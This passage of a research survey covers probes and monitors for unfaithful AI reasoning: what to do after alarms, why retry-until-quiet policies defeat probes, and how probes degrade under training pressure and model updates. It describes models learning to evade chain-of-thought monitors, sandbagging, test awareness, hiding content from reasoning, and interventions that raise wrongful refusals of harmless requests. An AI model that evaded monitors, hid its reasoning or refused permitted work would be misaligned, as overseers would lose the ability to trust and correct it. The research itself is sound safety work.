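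When a safeguard against misuse raises a false alarm, the user loses, but the people it protects are mostly strangers. A user therefore can't reasonably ask to switch off a check for weapons requests. By contrast, misleading reasoning about a diagnosis or a purchase mainly harms the user who reads it, and the same user loses if the software withholds a good answer. That user could sensibly choose how cautious the monitor should be. It is harder to leave the choice to the user when an agent acts on other people's files, money or data.

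## What to do after an alarm

After an alarm, the software can stop the model, hold the output for a person to review, show the output with a warning, have the model try again, ask it to recheck its work, or steer its activations. Most of the alternatives to stopping do less damage when the alarm is false, so the stopping rule justifies using them on weaker evidence. But they also help less when the alarm is correct, and some of them create new errors.

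| Response | What it needs | What it costs | What a false alarm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A safe point to stop at | The rest of the output | The user loses a good answer |
| Withhold for review | A reviewer with more to go on than the text | Staff time and delay | A good answer arrives late |
| Warn the user | A message specific enough to act on | The user's attention | The user distrusts a good answer |
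| Regenerate | A model that can do better on another try | At least one more output | A wrong answer may replace a right one |
| Ask for a recheck | A model that finds the problem when asked | A few extra tokens | Usually little |
| Steer | A vector that works on this model | Some accuracy and some garbled text | Sound reasoning changes |

Review takes a lot of time when bad outputs are rare. In the earlier example, with about 125 false alarms for each correct one, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each output works for more than ten hours to find one bad answer. The reviewer also needs more than the chain of thought, because reasoning that omits a hint can look sound. For the cancer question, the software could rerun the prompt without the hint and show both answers side by side.

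A warning such as "this answer may depend on a note that marked fish as correct" is more useful than "this reasoning may be unreliable" because it gives the user something to check. A probe that outputs a single score supports only the vaguer warning. The probes in Mirtaheri and Belkin's second set identify the option a hint points to, so they could at least supply the word "fish" for the more specific one.

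### Stopping an agent partway through a task

Suppose an agent is changing a customer's flight, and the monitor stops the agent after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one. The customer now has no ticket, which is worse than if the agent had finished or never started.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by how far they can be undone. Searching for fares is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing. Editing a draft itinerary is reversible. Cancelling a ticket is compensable if the airline will reissue it for a fee, and emailing the customer's employer is irreversible. A monitor for this agent should therefore check before the cancellation, then let the agent either cancel the ticket and send the email or do neither.

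*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting bad steps from the agent's transcript doesn't reverse file writes or requests already sent to other computers. It cites experiments in which saved copies of the system restored local files where rewinding the transcript had failed. In other experiments it cites, holding external actions in a buffer until a check had passed reduced irreversible mistakes. The software also has to remove the abandoned steps from the agent's history and long-term memory, or the agent may load them again later.

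*Cordon* (2026) extends the buffer to a whole task. It treats the task as one transaction, like a bank transfer that either completes or doesn't happen, and delays irreversible effects until it can check the task as a whole. A false alarm before that check causes little more than a delay. The method doesn't suit some tasks, such as those where an agent needs the airline's confirmation number for its next step and can't wait until the end to send the booking.

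Work under way can also continue after a model is stopped. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, describe servers that abort a request while its buffered output and unfinished jobs continue to affect the application. Their system withdraws the old run's permission to publish anything before it cleans up. When they replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, the system let no outdated output through.

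Pausing is often better than ending the run. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, counts a pause as safe if the agent stops making changes, holds or cancels pending operations, saves its place, reports its status and waits for clearance. But agents can have trouble resuming after an interruption. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six strong models on web tasks that users interrupted with new instructions, and the agents often continued with outdated assumptions. An agent that resumes after a false alarm may make similar mistakes, so a false alarm can cause errors as well as delay.

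### Three attempts at repair

A repair would avoid most of these drawbacks if it worked reliably. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested three kinds of repair, using a probe to trigger them. They gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as the result of 3 + 3 instead of 3 × 3. Other planted errors added one to the result, multiplied it by ten, used the wrong unit or took the wrong percentage. The dataset has 1,400 versions of 500 problems. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without its reasoning mode.

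Goel and colleagues found that linear probes separated contexts with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five set-ups, and of at least 0.916 on kinds of error missing from the probes' training data. They then tested whether the probe's score could distinguish, among the cases with a planted error, those where the error had spoiled an answer that the model otherwise got right. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. How long the score stayed high over the steps didn't help either, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

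An almost perfect detector of a cause can thus be useless for predicting its effect. The planted errors lowered accuracy by at most eight percentage points outside the reasoning mode, so a monitor that stopped the model at every alarm would mostly stop runs whose outcome the error hadn't changed. (Many of those answers were wrong anyway, because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems.)

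When the probe's score passed a threshold, the software made one of three responses:

- It added an instruction to recheck the work.
- It deleted the answer to the previous step and had the model generate that step again.
- It sampled several versions of the current step, normally four, and kept the one with the lowest probe score. Goel and colleagues call this branch-and-pick.

The fullest results cover 65 problems on Qwen2.5-3B:

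| Response | Wrong answers rescued | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, branch-and-pick fixed four wrong answers and broke no correct ones. According to the abstract, the recheck instruction and regeneration both broke correct answers about as often as they fixed wrong ones. In the detailed results, however, the recheck instruction did neither.

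These counts are too small to show which method works best. If every changed answer were equally likely to be a rescue or a break, four rescues and no breaks would still occur one time in sixteen. Regeneration seemed to work well on unit errors, rescuing seven answers and breaking one, and badly on percentage errors, rescuing two and breaking four. But each kind of error had only 9 to 16 problems, and a live monitor wouldn't identify the kind of error. Branch-and-pick also required about ten times as much computation for inference.

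Before regeneration, the probe fired on 96% to 100% of the problems with a planted error. Afterwards it fired on only 32% to 39%, with no matching gain in accuracy. This matters for any monitor because a probe can stop firing while the answer is still wrong.

The probe may not be necessary for picking among several answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose a correct answer from four candidates on 34 of 39 questions. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, chose correctly on 35. On 32 questions where every candidate had a readable final answer, the probe was right on 27 and the selector on 24, a difference that could easily be chance. Goel and colleagues' branching method needs a control like this before its success can be attributed to the activations.

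### When a retry pays

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out how accurate an alarm must be before a retry does more good than harm. Let π be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, R the chance that a retry repairs a wrong answer, and D the chance that it damages a correct one. For each flagged answer, the expected gain is πR and the expected loss is (1 − π)D. A retry pays when πR > (1 − π)D, which rearranges to

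π > D / (R + D)

Hegde tested retrying flagged answers with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on school mathematics. The detector read only the text. It flagged 540 answers, of which 87.6% were wrong (about 473 wrong and 67 right). Retrying corrected 58 of the wrong answers and made 50 of the right ones wrong. The repair rate R is therefore about 0.12 and the damage rate D about 0.75, so the break-even precision is 0.75 / 0.87, or about 86%, just below the detector's 87.6%.

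Better detection would have helped only a little. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained 66 correct answers out of 1,319 questions, because the model rarely solved a question on the second try after failing on the first. A stronger model should fix more bad outputs and damage fewer good ones. But the formula implies that when bad outputs are rare, retrying helps overall only if it almost never damages good outputs. If only 0.8% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier example, and retrying fixes half of the bad outputs, it must damage fewer than 0.4% of the good ones to produce a net gain.

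When a hint in the prompt triggers the alarm, a plain retry is also the wrong repair, because the hint is still there. The software would do better to remove the hint and restart the reasoning. This works only if the alarm identifies the hint and the hint isn't legitimate evidence. For example, a forecasting model will make worse forecasts if the software removes every article that influences it.

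### Why retrying until the probe is quiet backfires

The simplest automatic policy is to regenerate whenever the probe fires and show the user the first output that doesn't trigger it. This can undo most of the probe's protection.

If a prompt always leads the model to a misleading answer and the probe has a recall of 40%, a single attempt gets past the probe 60% of the time. If the software can retry after each alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance that a misleading answer reaches the user within k attempts is 1 − 0.4ᵏ, which is 84% for two attempts, 94% for three and 99% for five. The chance rises because each retry produces another misleading answer that the probe may miss.

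When a mixture of prompts is retried, the good ones tend to pass early. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in code checked by tests. On any one task, each attempt is as likely as the last to pass with a hidden bug. But the easy tasks pass within a few attempts, and the hard tasks that remain are more likely to pass with a hidden bug. If a hidden bug does enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero.

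Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the effect. They grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, and had human experts re-examine a sample of the accepted answers.

| Attempts needed | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

Two language models judging the same question put the last figure at only 24% and 13%, so a developer who audited the retries with another model might miss the problem. The checker in this experiment looked for correct mathematics and didn't read activations, but the argument also applies to checkers that do, because it depends only on the checker making some mistakes.

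Limiting retries reduces the chance that a bad output gets past the checker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a bound on how much an imperfect checker lowers the success rate, compared with one that accepts no bad outputs. The loss is at most the number of attempts times the share of bad outputs the checker accepts. If the checker accepts 1% of bad outputs, the loss over three attempts is at most three percentage points. If it accepts 60%, the bound exceeds 100 points by the second attempt and guarantees nothing. Probes for unfaithful reasoning are closer to the second case, so developers should probably allow at most one retry before the software withholds the output or sends it for review.

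Logging helps because earlier alarms are still evidence that a prompt leads to misleading output. Suppose 1% of prompts always do and the rest never do, and the probe has a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The odds that a prompt is one of the 1% start at 1 to 99. Each alarm multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, and each attempt without an alarm multiplies them by 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. After three alarms and then one attempt without an alarm, the odds are about 323 to 99, a probability of 77%. Software that uses only the last attempt would calculate a probability of 0.6%.

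The real figure would be lower than 77%, since whatever caused a false alarm on the first attempt may well cause another on the second. The developer should log every attempt with its score and report how often the probe fires on first attempts, because the alarm rate on the outputs that users see will be zero by construction. A different probe, or a text monitor that played no part in the selection, should make the final check.

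### Steering the model to disclose an influence

Steering shifts the model's activations to try to change what it writes, whereas regeneration samples again from the unchanged model in the hope of a better result. Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026), in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, found directions in the middle and late layers that partly separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning, and shifted the activations along them. In the best case, this made 46% of the unfaithful chains faithful, with side effects below 5%.

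Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how widely such an effect holds. They used three models, three sets of multiple-choice questions and four kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Their basic vector was the average activations from chains that mention the hint minus the average from chains that don't. They added it at every generated token and measured

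change = (chains that start mentioning the hint − chains that stop mentioning it) / all chains

On GPQA, steering Gemma 3 12B made 22% of chains start mentioning a professor's opinion and 16% stop, a net gain of only 6 percentage points. Much of the steering there just changed the text haphazardly, so counting only the chains that started mentioning the opinion would overstate how well steering works.

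It worked far better for the same model on MMLU:

| Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, professor's opinion as the hint | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 62% | 89% |
| Answer is the hinted option | 32% | 35% |
| Share of hinted answers that don't mention the hint | 31% | 5% |

The last row shows hidden hint use, which fell only from 33% to 23% and from 39% to 37% on the other two question sets. Steering made little consistent difference in the two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B. Where steering worked, the choice of training data hardly mattered. A vector trained on one kind of hint did about as well on the others, and so did a vector built from a general sentence about considering the hints in a problem. This is encouraging for a deployed monitor, because its developers can't know in advance what the hints will look like.

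Steering increased disclosure of the hint, but the model still chose the hinted wrong answer about as often as before. Mentioning the hint also doesn't establish that the model used it, since 89% of the steered chains mentioned it but only 35% of the answers followed it. Steering lowered accuracy by up to seven points, with the largest drop for Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, where disclosure improved most. It also made 2% to 3% more of the chains incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues relied on a single language model as judge and didn't compare its judgments with those of human readers. They also steered every output from its first token, so their results don't show what would happen if an alarm switched the steering on halfway through.

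Steering a model too strongly can undo the benefit. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) steered a model that departed from the documents it was working with without saying so, and raised the share of faithful responses from 76% to 93% on 100 cases. At roughly twice the best strength, the effect collapsed. Steering can also cause the problem it is meant to fix. When Cox and colleagues steered models towards a new answer, the models invented false premises to support it.

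In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They then steered the models along the directions the probes had found, at six strengths. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any model.

The two sets of results are compatible. A model can disclose a hint by repeating something in its prompt, but correcting a trivia answer requires a fact that it may never have learned. Roy and colleagues also steered at one layer and only once, just before the first word of the answer, while Nguyen and colleagues steered at every token. Six of the seven models had not been trained to follow instructions. The result therefore doesn't rule out correcting errors by steering, but a developer can't assume that a direction that detects an error will also fix it. Roy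 and colleagues recommend that the model decline to answer after an alarm, or look the fact up before it writes anything.

Steering also interferes with the probe that called for it. If the software adds αv to the activations h at the layer the probe reads, the probe computes

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Steering the model by adding αv to its activations changes the score of a linear probe with weights w by α(w·v). The score therefore falls whenever α(w·v) is negative, even if the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, if the score before the sigmoid is 2, α = 3 and w·v = −1, the new score is −1 and the alarm stops. Only the later text, or a probe trained and tested on steered outputs, can show whether the steering worked.

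### Correcting the reasoning as it unfolds

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MONICA*, did let an alarm control the steering. Their target was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. At regular intervals, the software averages the activations over the last few tokens, and linear probes at several layers turn them into scores between 0 and 1. If the highest score passes a threshold, the software sets the steering strength for the text that follows:

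strength = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × average score

If the strength can range from 1 to 5 and the average score is 0.75, the strength is 4. A low-scoring alarm produces a weaker push than a high-scoring one, which limits the damage if the alarm is false.

Hu and colleagues compared MONICA with majority voting, self-reflection, fine-tuning and constant steering on three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. MONICA ranked first or second on 33 of 48 measures, but its gains over leaving the model alone were modest. For an 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU, it raised the share of correct final answers by 0.7 to 6 percentage points, depending on the hint. On GPQA with the answer planted in a tag, the models gave the planted answer 52% of the time under MONICA, more than under any of the other four methods, although the results varied a lot between models.

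Every hint in these tests pointed to a wrong answer. In ordinary use, the user is often right, and pushing the model away from agreement could then make a good answer worse, which the experiments don't measure. MONICA also doesn't check whether the reasoning mentions the user's opinion, so it treats open and hidden agreement alike.

Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SOMA*, escalate in two stages and need no activations. About every 256 tokens, the reasoning model pauses, and a fast decision model called Jev reads the text and estimates the probability p that a described behaviour is present. One such behaviour is noticing that a problem lacks necessary information and trying to answer it anyway. The software keeps a running score:

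new S = the larger of 0 and S + ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability above 0.5 raises S and one below 0.5 lowers it. The first time S rises above zero, the software inserts a reminder into the reasoning and resets S. If S then reaches a threshold, which usually takes more than one high probability, the software ends the reasoning and starts the reply with a refusal. With a threshold of 4, for example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95 after the reminder take S to 2.2, 1.8 and 4.7, so the software ends the reasoning after the third probability.

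| Questions | Measure | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Declined without SOMA | 70.5% | 38.2% |
| Unanswerable | Declined with SOMA | 87.2% | 59.4% |
| Answerable | Wrongly declined without SOMA | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Answerable | Wrongly declined with SOMA | 8.0% | 4.8% |

The reminders contributed almost nothing to this result. In a smaller test with reminders and no takeovers, Qwen3-8B declined 74% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 72% when left alone, and the Llama model declined fewer than it did without reminders. Goel and colleagues' recheck instruction had no effect either. A general request to check again seems to help little, at least for models of this size. Naming the suspected influence may work better, since larger models' self-reports did well when Hollinsworth and colleagues asked them about an answer key.

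As with a stop, the model can't recover from a mistaken takeover. Qian and colleagues therefore use 200 practice questions to set each threshold, choosing the lowest one at which the takeover spoils as few answers as possible. Even so, the share of answerable questions that the models wrongly declined more than doubled.

SOMA can act only on behaviour visible in the text, such as a gap that the model identifies but doesn't address. If the text omits a hint, a probe would have to supply p. The probe's scores would have to be calibrated first, because otherwise S could rise towards a takeover even when the reasoning is honest.

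## Whether the signal survives new data, training pressure and adversaries

A probe's weights and threshold stay fixed after training, but users send prompts unlike the training examples, the developer keeps training the model whose activations the probe reads, and some people try to evade the probe. A good test score therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on a new kind of prompt or after the next model update.

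### Inputs unlike the training data

Some probes work well on data unlike their training data. The probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat. The tests included one in which a model deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic data to detect high-stakes conversations. The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on varied real data, about the same as a medium-sized language model.

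The deception paper still calls its probe's performance insufficient as a robust defence. One reason for caution is that the 1% figure comes from chat unrelated to deception. Honest answers to questions about fraud would be a harder test.

Natural examples of misbehaviour are rare, so developers often train probes on text that the monitored model didn't write. They record the model's activations as it reads the text, but these may differ from its activations when it writes something similar itself. Kirch and colleagues (2025) tested probes for eight behaviours and found that the effect of using such text varied by behaviour. Changing the subject matter reduced the probes' performance more than changing the author did, and it affected deception probes most. If a developer has no suitable text from the monitored model, text by another author on the right subject is a better choice than the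 model's own text on a different subject.

Labels can also be distorted when the training text comes from a different model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that were trained on transcripts of Llama 3.1 8B solving school mathematics problems with and without an instruction to do badly. The probes failed on Oak, one of the test models. According to the paper, Llama is weaker than the models under test, so they may process even its sincere attempts as underperformance. Reasoning text could cause the same problem, because a larger model might process a small model's clumsy but sincere argument as a cover-up.

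A probe can also learn to recognise the setting in which a behaviour usually occurs instead of the behaviour itself. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested three methods of predicting harmful actions on three families of models and got negative results for all of them. Raghav's probe, which fired whether or not the agent was allowed to share the secret, had a similar fault. Such a probe works only as long as the setting and the behaviour occur together. This may be why probes trained on instructed rationalisations didn't transfer to the reasoning that human readers had labelled unfaithful.

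### What a penalty does to the written reasoning

Training can weaken a monitor even when the prompts stay the same. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and training reinforces both equally. Anyone reading only the text would see an improvement in either case.

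Baker and colleagues (2025) showed that models trained against a monitor of their chain of thought can learn to evade the monitor while continuing the behaviour it was meant to catch (cited in Wehner and Fritz, 2025, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*).

Grading reasoning text during training doesn't always damage monitoring. OpenAI once did this accidentally during reinforcement learning, investigated, and concluded that it was unlikely to have substantially affected monitoring. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The effect probably depends on how strong the training signal on the text is and how often it applies.

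### What a penalty does to the activations

This evidence concerns written reasoning. It doesn't show whether penalizing a model for setting off a probe has the same effect on its activations. Researchers have studied that question mostly with probes for harmful or toxic output.

A developer can use a probe's score in training in two ways. One is to add it to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

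loss = usual loss + λ × probe's score

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. Training then calculates how to change the activations to lower the score, which can happen without changing the model's behaviour. Alternatively, developers can use the score only to reward or rank finished outputs. Training then makes better-scoring outputs more likely, but it doesn't calculate how to lower the score through the activations.

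*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares using a probe's score in the loss with using it as a reward. When the score was part of the loss, the original probe's AUROC on a Mistral model fell to 0.30 after 400 updates, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Probes refitted to the trained model scored 0.83 to 0.87, so the activations still distinguished harmful answers from safe ones. When the same probe served as a reward, the study's monitoring score stayed at 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 for training without any penalty for harm.

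A developer who tracked only the number of alarms could easily misread the first result, because a failing probe and a safer model both produce fewer alarms. Only labelled test cases can distinguish them. Moving the old probe to another layer didn't help either. The penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because training also changes the earlier layers that feed into layer 19.

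The safer method can make models refuse more harmless requests. In one version of the reward, the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model. Models trained with this version refused 14% to 20% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless requests that can look dangerous, compared with 2% to 10% for models trained with the score in the loss.

Wehner and Fritz tested both approaches on Gemma 3 1B. For the ranking approach, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and either a probe or a text classifier picked the least and most toxic replies. Training then made the model more likely to write replies like the least toxic one and less likely to write replies like the most toxic one. For the loss approach, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with or without a penalty from a probe. Wehner and Fritz then measured the AUROC of probes not used to train the model and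 of new probes trained on the changed model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier ranks replies | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe ranks replies | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes rank replies | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Imitation, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

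Surprisingly, the probes lost the most accuracy when a text classifier did the ranking and no probe was used in training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that ranking by a probe helps preserve the features the probe uses during training. The results are noisy because each method had only one training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, which makes it hard to distinguish 11% from 15%.

Adding the penalty to the loss weakened the probe much less here than in the Mistral experiment. The single probe used in the penalty still had an AUROC of 0.94 after training. But the penalty also barely changed the model's behaviour, so it may have been too weak to test the probe properly. Toxicity is also visible in the text, so it is easier to detect than unfaithful reasoning.

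Training can undermine a probe even when it doesn't penalize the probe's score. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models in early experiments wrote longer responses as training went on, and this was enough to get past probes that averaged over all tokens or read only the last one. The researchers switched to a probe based on one of Google's designs for Gemini, which uses attention pooling and keeps the highest result from several attention heads. Its scores were robust to response length.

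### Ordinary model updates

Developers also update models for reasons unrelated to monitoring. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested old probes on fine-tuned and compressed versions of the models they were trained on. Many lost accuracy, but retraining them on the new activations recovered most of it. Training a model to protect private information did the most damage to the probes for private information. Similarly, training a model to explain itself more honestly might damage the probe that checks whether it does. However, safety training left the probes for refusals comparatively stable, so training a behavior doesn't always damage the probe for it.

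An update can also spoil a threshold without affecting the AUROC. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.90, its scores for good and bad outputs follow bell curves of equal width, and its threshold flags 5% of good outputs. If an update shifts every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but the error rates change:

| Shift in all scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
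| None | 0.90 | 5% | 57% |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 0.90 | 13% | 75% |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.90 | 1.6% | 37% |

Wehner and Fritz think something like the last row happened in their loss experiments, and that a lower threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy. The reverse can also happen. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) re-examines the update from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-following version, where Das and Fioretto had found that old probes became less accurate at most layers. The false-positive rate at the old threshold stayed within a factor of two. But a doubling from 5% would still add 5,000 false alarms per 100,000 outputs, so a developer has to recheck both the ranking and the threshold.

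### Whether harder-to-read text makes probes more necessary

Reasoning text is also becoming less useful to monitors. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release.

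*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives AISI's main figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

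OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that reasoning text will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

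OpenAI was more optimistic in March 2026, when it found that models had little control over their reasoning text and that this control fell quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The November result doesn't strictly contradict this, since it shows only that reinforcement learning can increase control. But the change within eight months suggests that developers should measure this control in each new model.

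These findings strengthen the case for reading activations. If a model does the equivalent of 40 minutes' work without writing anything, the evidence of how it did so is in its activations. The activations (Z_L) then contain more information that the text (Z_T) lacks, so by the information-theory result an ideal activation monitor has a bigger advantage.

A real probe may not share that advantage, because it detects only the property it was trained on, and nobody has labels for the intermediate steps of a long unwritten computation. Reinforcement learning that changes the text also moves the activations away from those the probe learned. Test awareness may be another problem. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A probe trained on such runs may partly learn to detect the model's recognition of a test, and then miss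 the target behaviour in real use.

AISI's Taylor, giving a personal view, writes that looking inside a model can usually reveal hidden goals that researchers have planted and the model is aware of, but that such tests may be on "easy-mode" compared with what is to come. Model size alone hasn't stopped probes from working so far, since Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes worked well on most of the larger models when an answer key had changed the answer. On balance, the trends make evidence from activations more valuable to developers, but give no reason to expect that today's probes will keep providing it.

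### Keeping a probe reliable

Adversaries can also degrade probes deliberately, so good results on ordinary inputs don't make a probe secure.

The most direct defence against training pressure is to keep the probe's scores out of training, but they can influence it by accident. For example, the software may retry each output until the probe stops firing. If the developer later trains a new model on the outputs that users saw, that model learns from text the probe selected. Keeping the probe out of training also isn't enough by itself, as the losses under Wehner and Fritz's text classifier show.

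As a check, a developer can use one probe to stop outputs and keep another only for audits. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on different sets of 500 examples, and the average cosine similarity between their weights was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two probes can therefore detect the same property in fairly different ways, and a change that defeats one may leave the other working. This protection is limited, though, because the Mistral experiment damaged the original probes across most of the layers at once.

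Checking whether either probe still works requires fresh labelled cases, and a test set can be too small to reveal a serious decline. With 200 bad cases before an update and 200 after it, a drop in recall from 40% to 30% is only just distinguishable from chance.

Training a probe on varied data helps it handle unfamiliar inputs. For unfaithful reasoning, that data should include prompts without hints, hard questions the model answers honestly, and reasoning that mentions a hint but rejects it. Kirch and colleagues' results suggest covering the subjects users ask about before trying to make the examples perfectly natural. Producing the examples need not take much work, since Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that probes trained on fixed templates did nearly as well as probes trained on responses generated for the purpose.

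Retraining the probes after each model update has the best evidence behind it. It recovered most of the lost performance in the Mistral experiment and in the tests of model updates. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies a more frequent version, with probes that keep learning while the model trains. All of these methods need labels, which are much easier to get for toxic text than for reasoning that hides something. Labels based on reading the chain of thought will become less reliable as that text does. Hint tests avoid part of this problem because the label depends on whether the answer changes, so a developer can rerun them on every new version of the model.

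Pairing a probe with a text monitor helps because they can fail for different reasons. Penalizing the written reasoning during training can hide a shortcut from the text monitor while the probe still works. A model update can make the probe outdated without making the text harder to read. The proposal depends on comparing their outputs, so a developer should test each separately after an update. For example, if the text monitor starts to miss acknowledgements of a hint, the number of mismatches will rise even though the model's reasoning is no less honest.

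Developers may also be able to make the text more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding reasoning for how much information it carries about the model's own output. Given the prompt, this can be written as

information = uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning − uncertainty after reading it

If a model answers A and B equally often, a reader who hasn't seen its reasoning has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits of information about the answer.

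The reward needs no labels and no monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy the monitor that will later check it. Bakker and Anwar's team tested the reward on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one trained against a monitor, and it improved monitorability in all three. On models without this problem, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

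This should help most when the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful, because such reasoning predicts the answer poorly. It may help little when the reasoning omits a hint. In the cancer question, a one-sided argument for fish predicts the answer "fish" almost perfectly, so the model could earn nearly the full reward without mentioning the hint.
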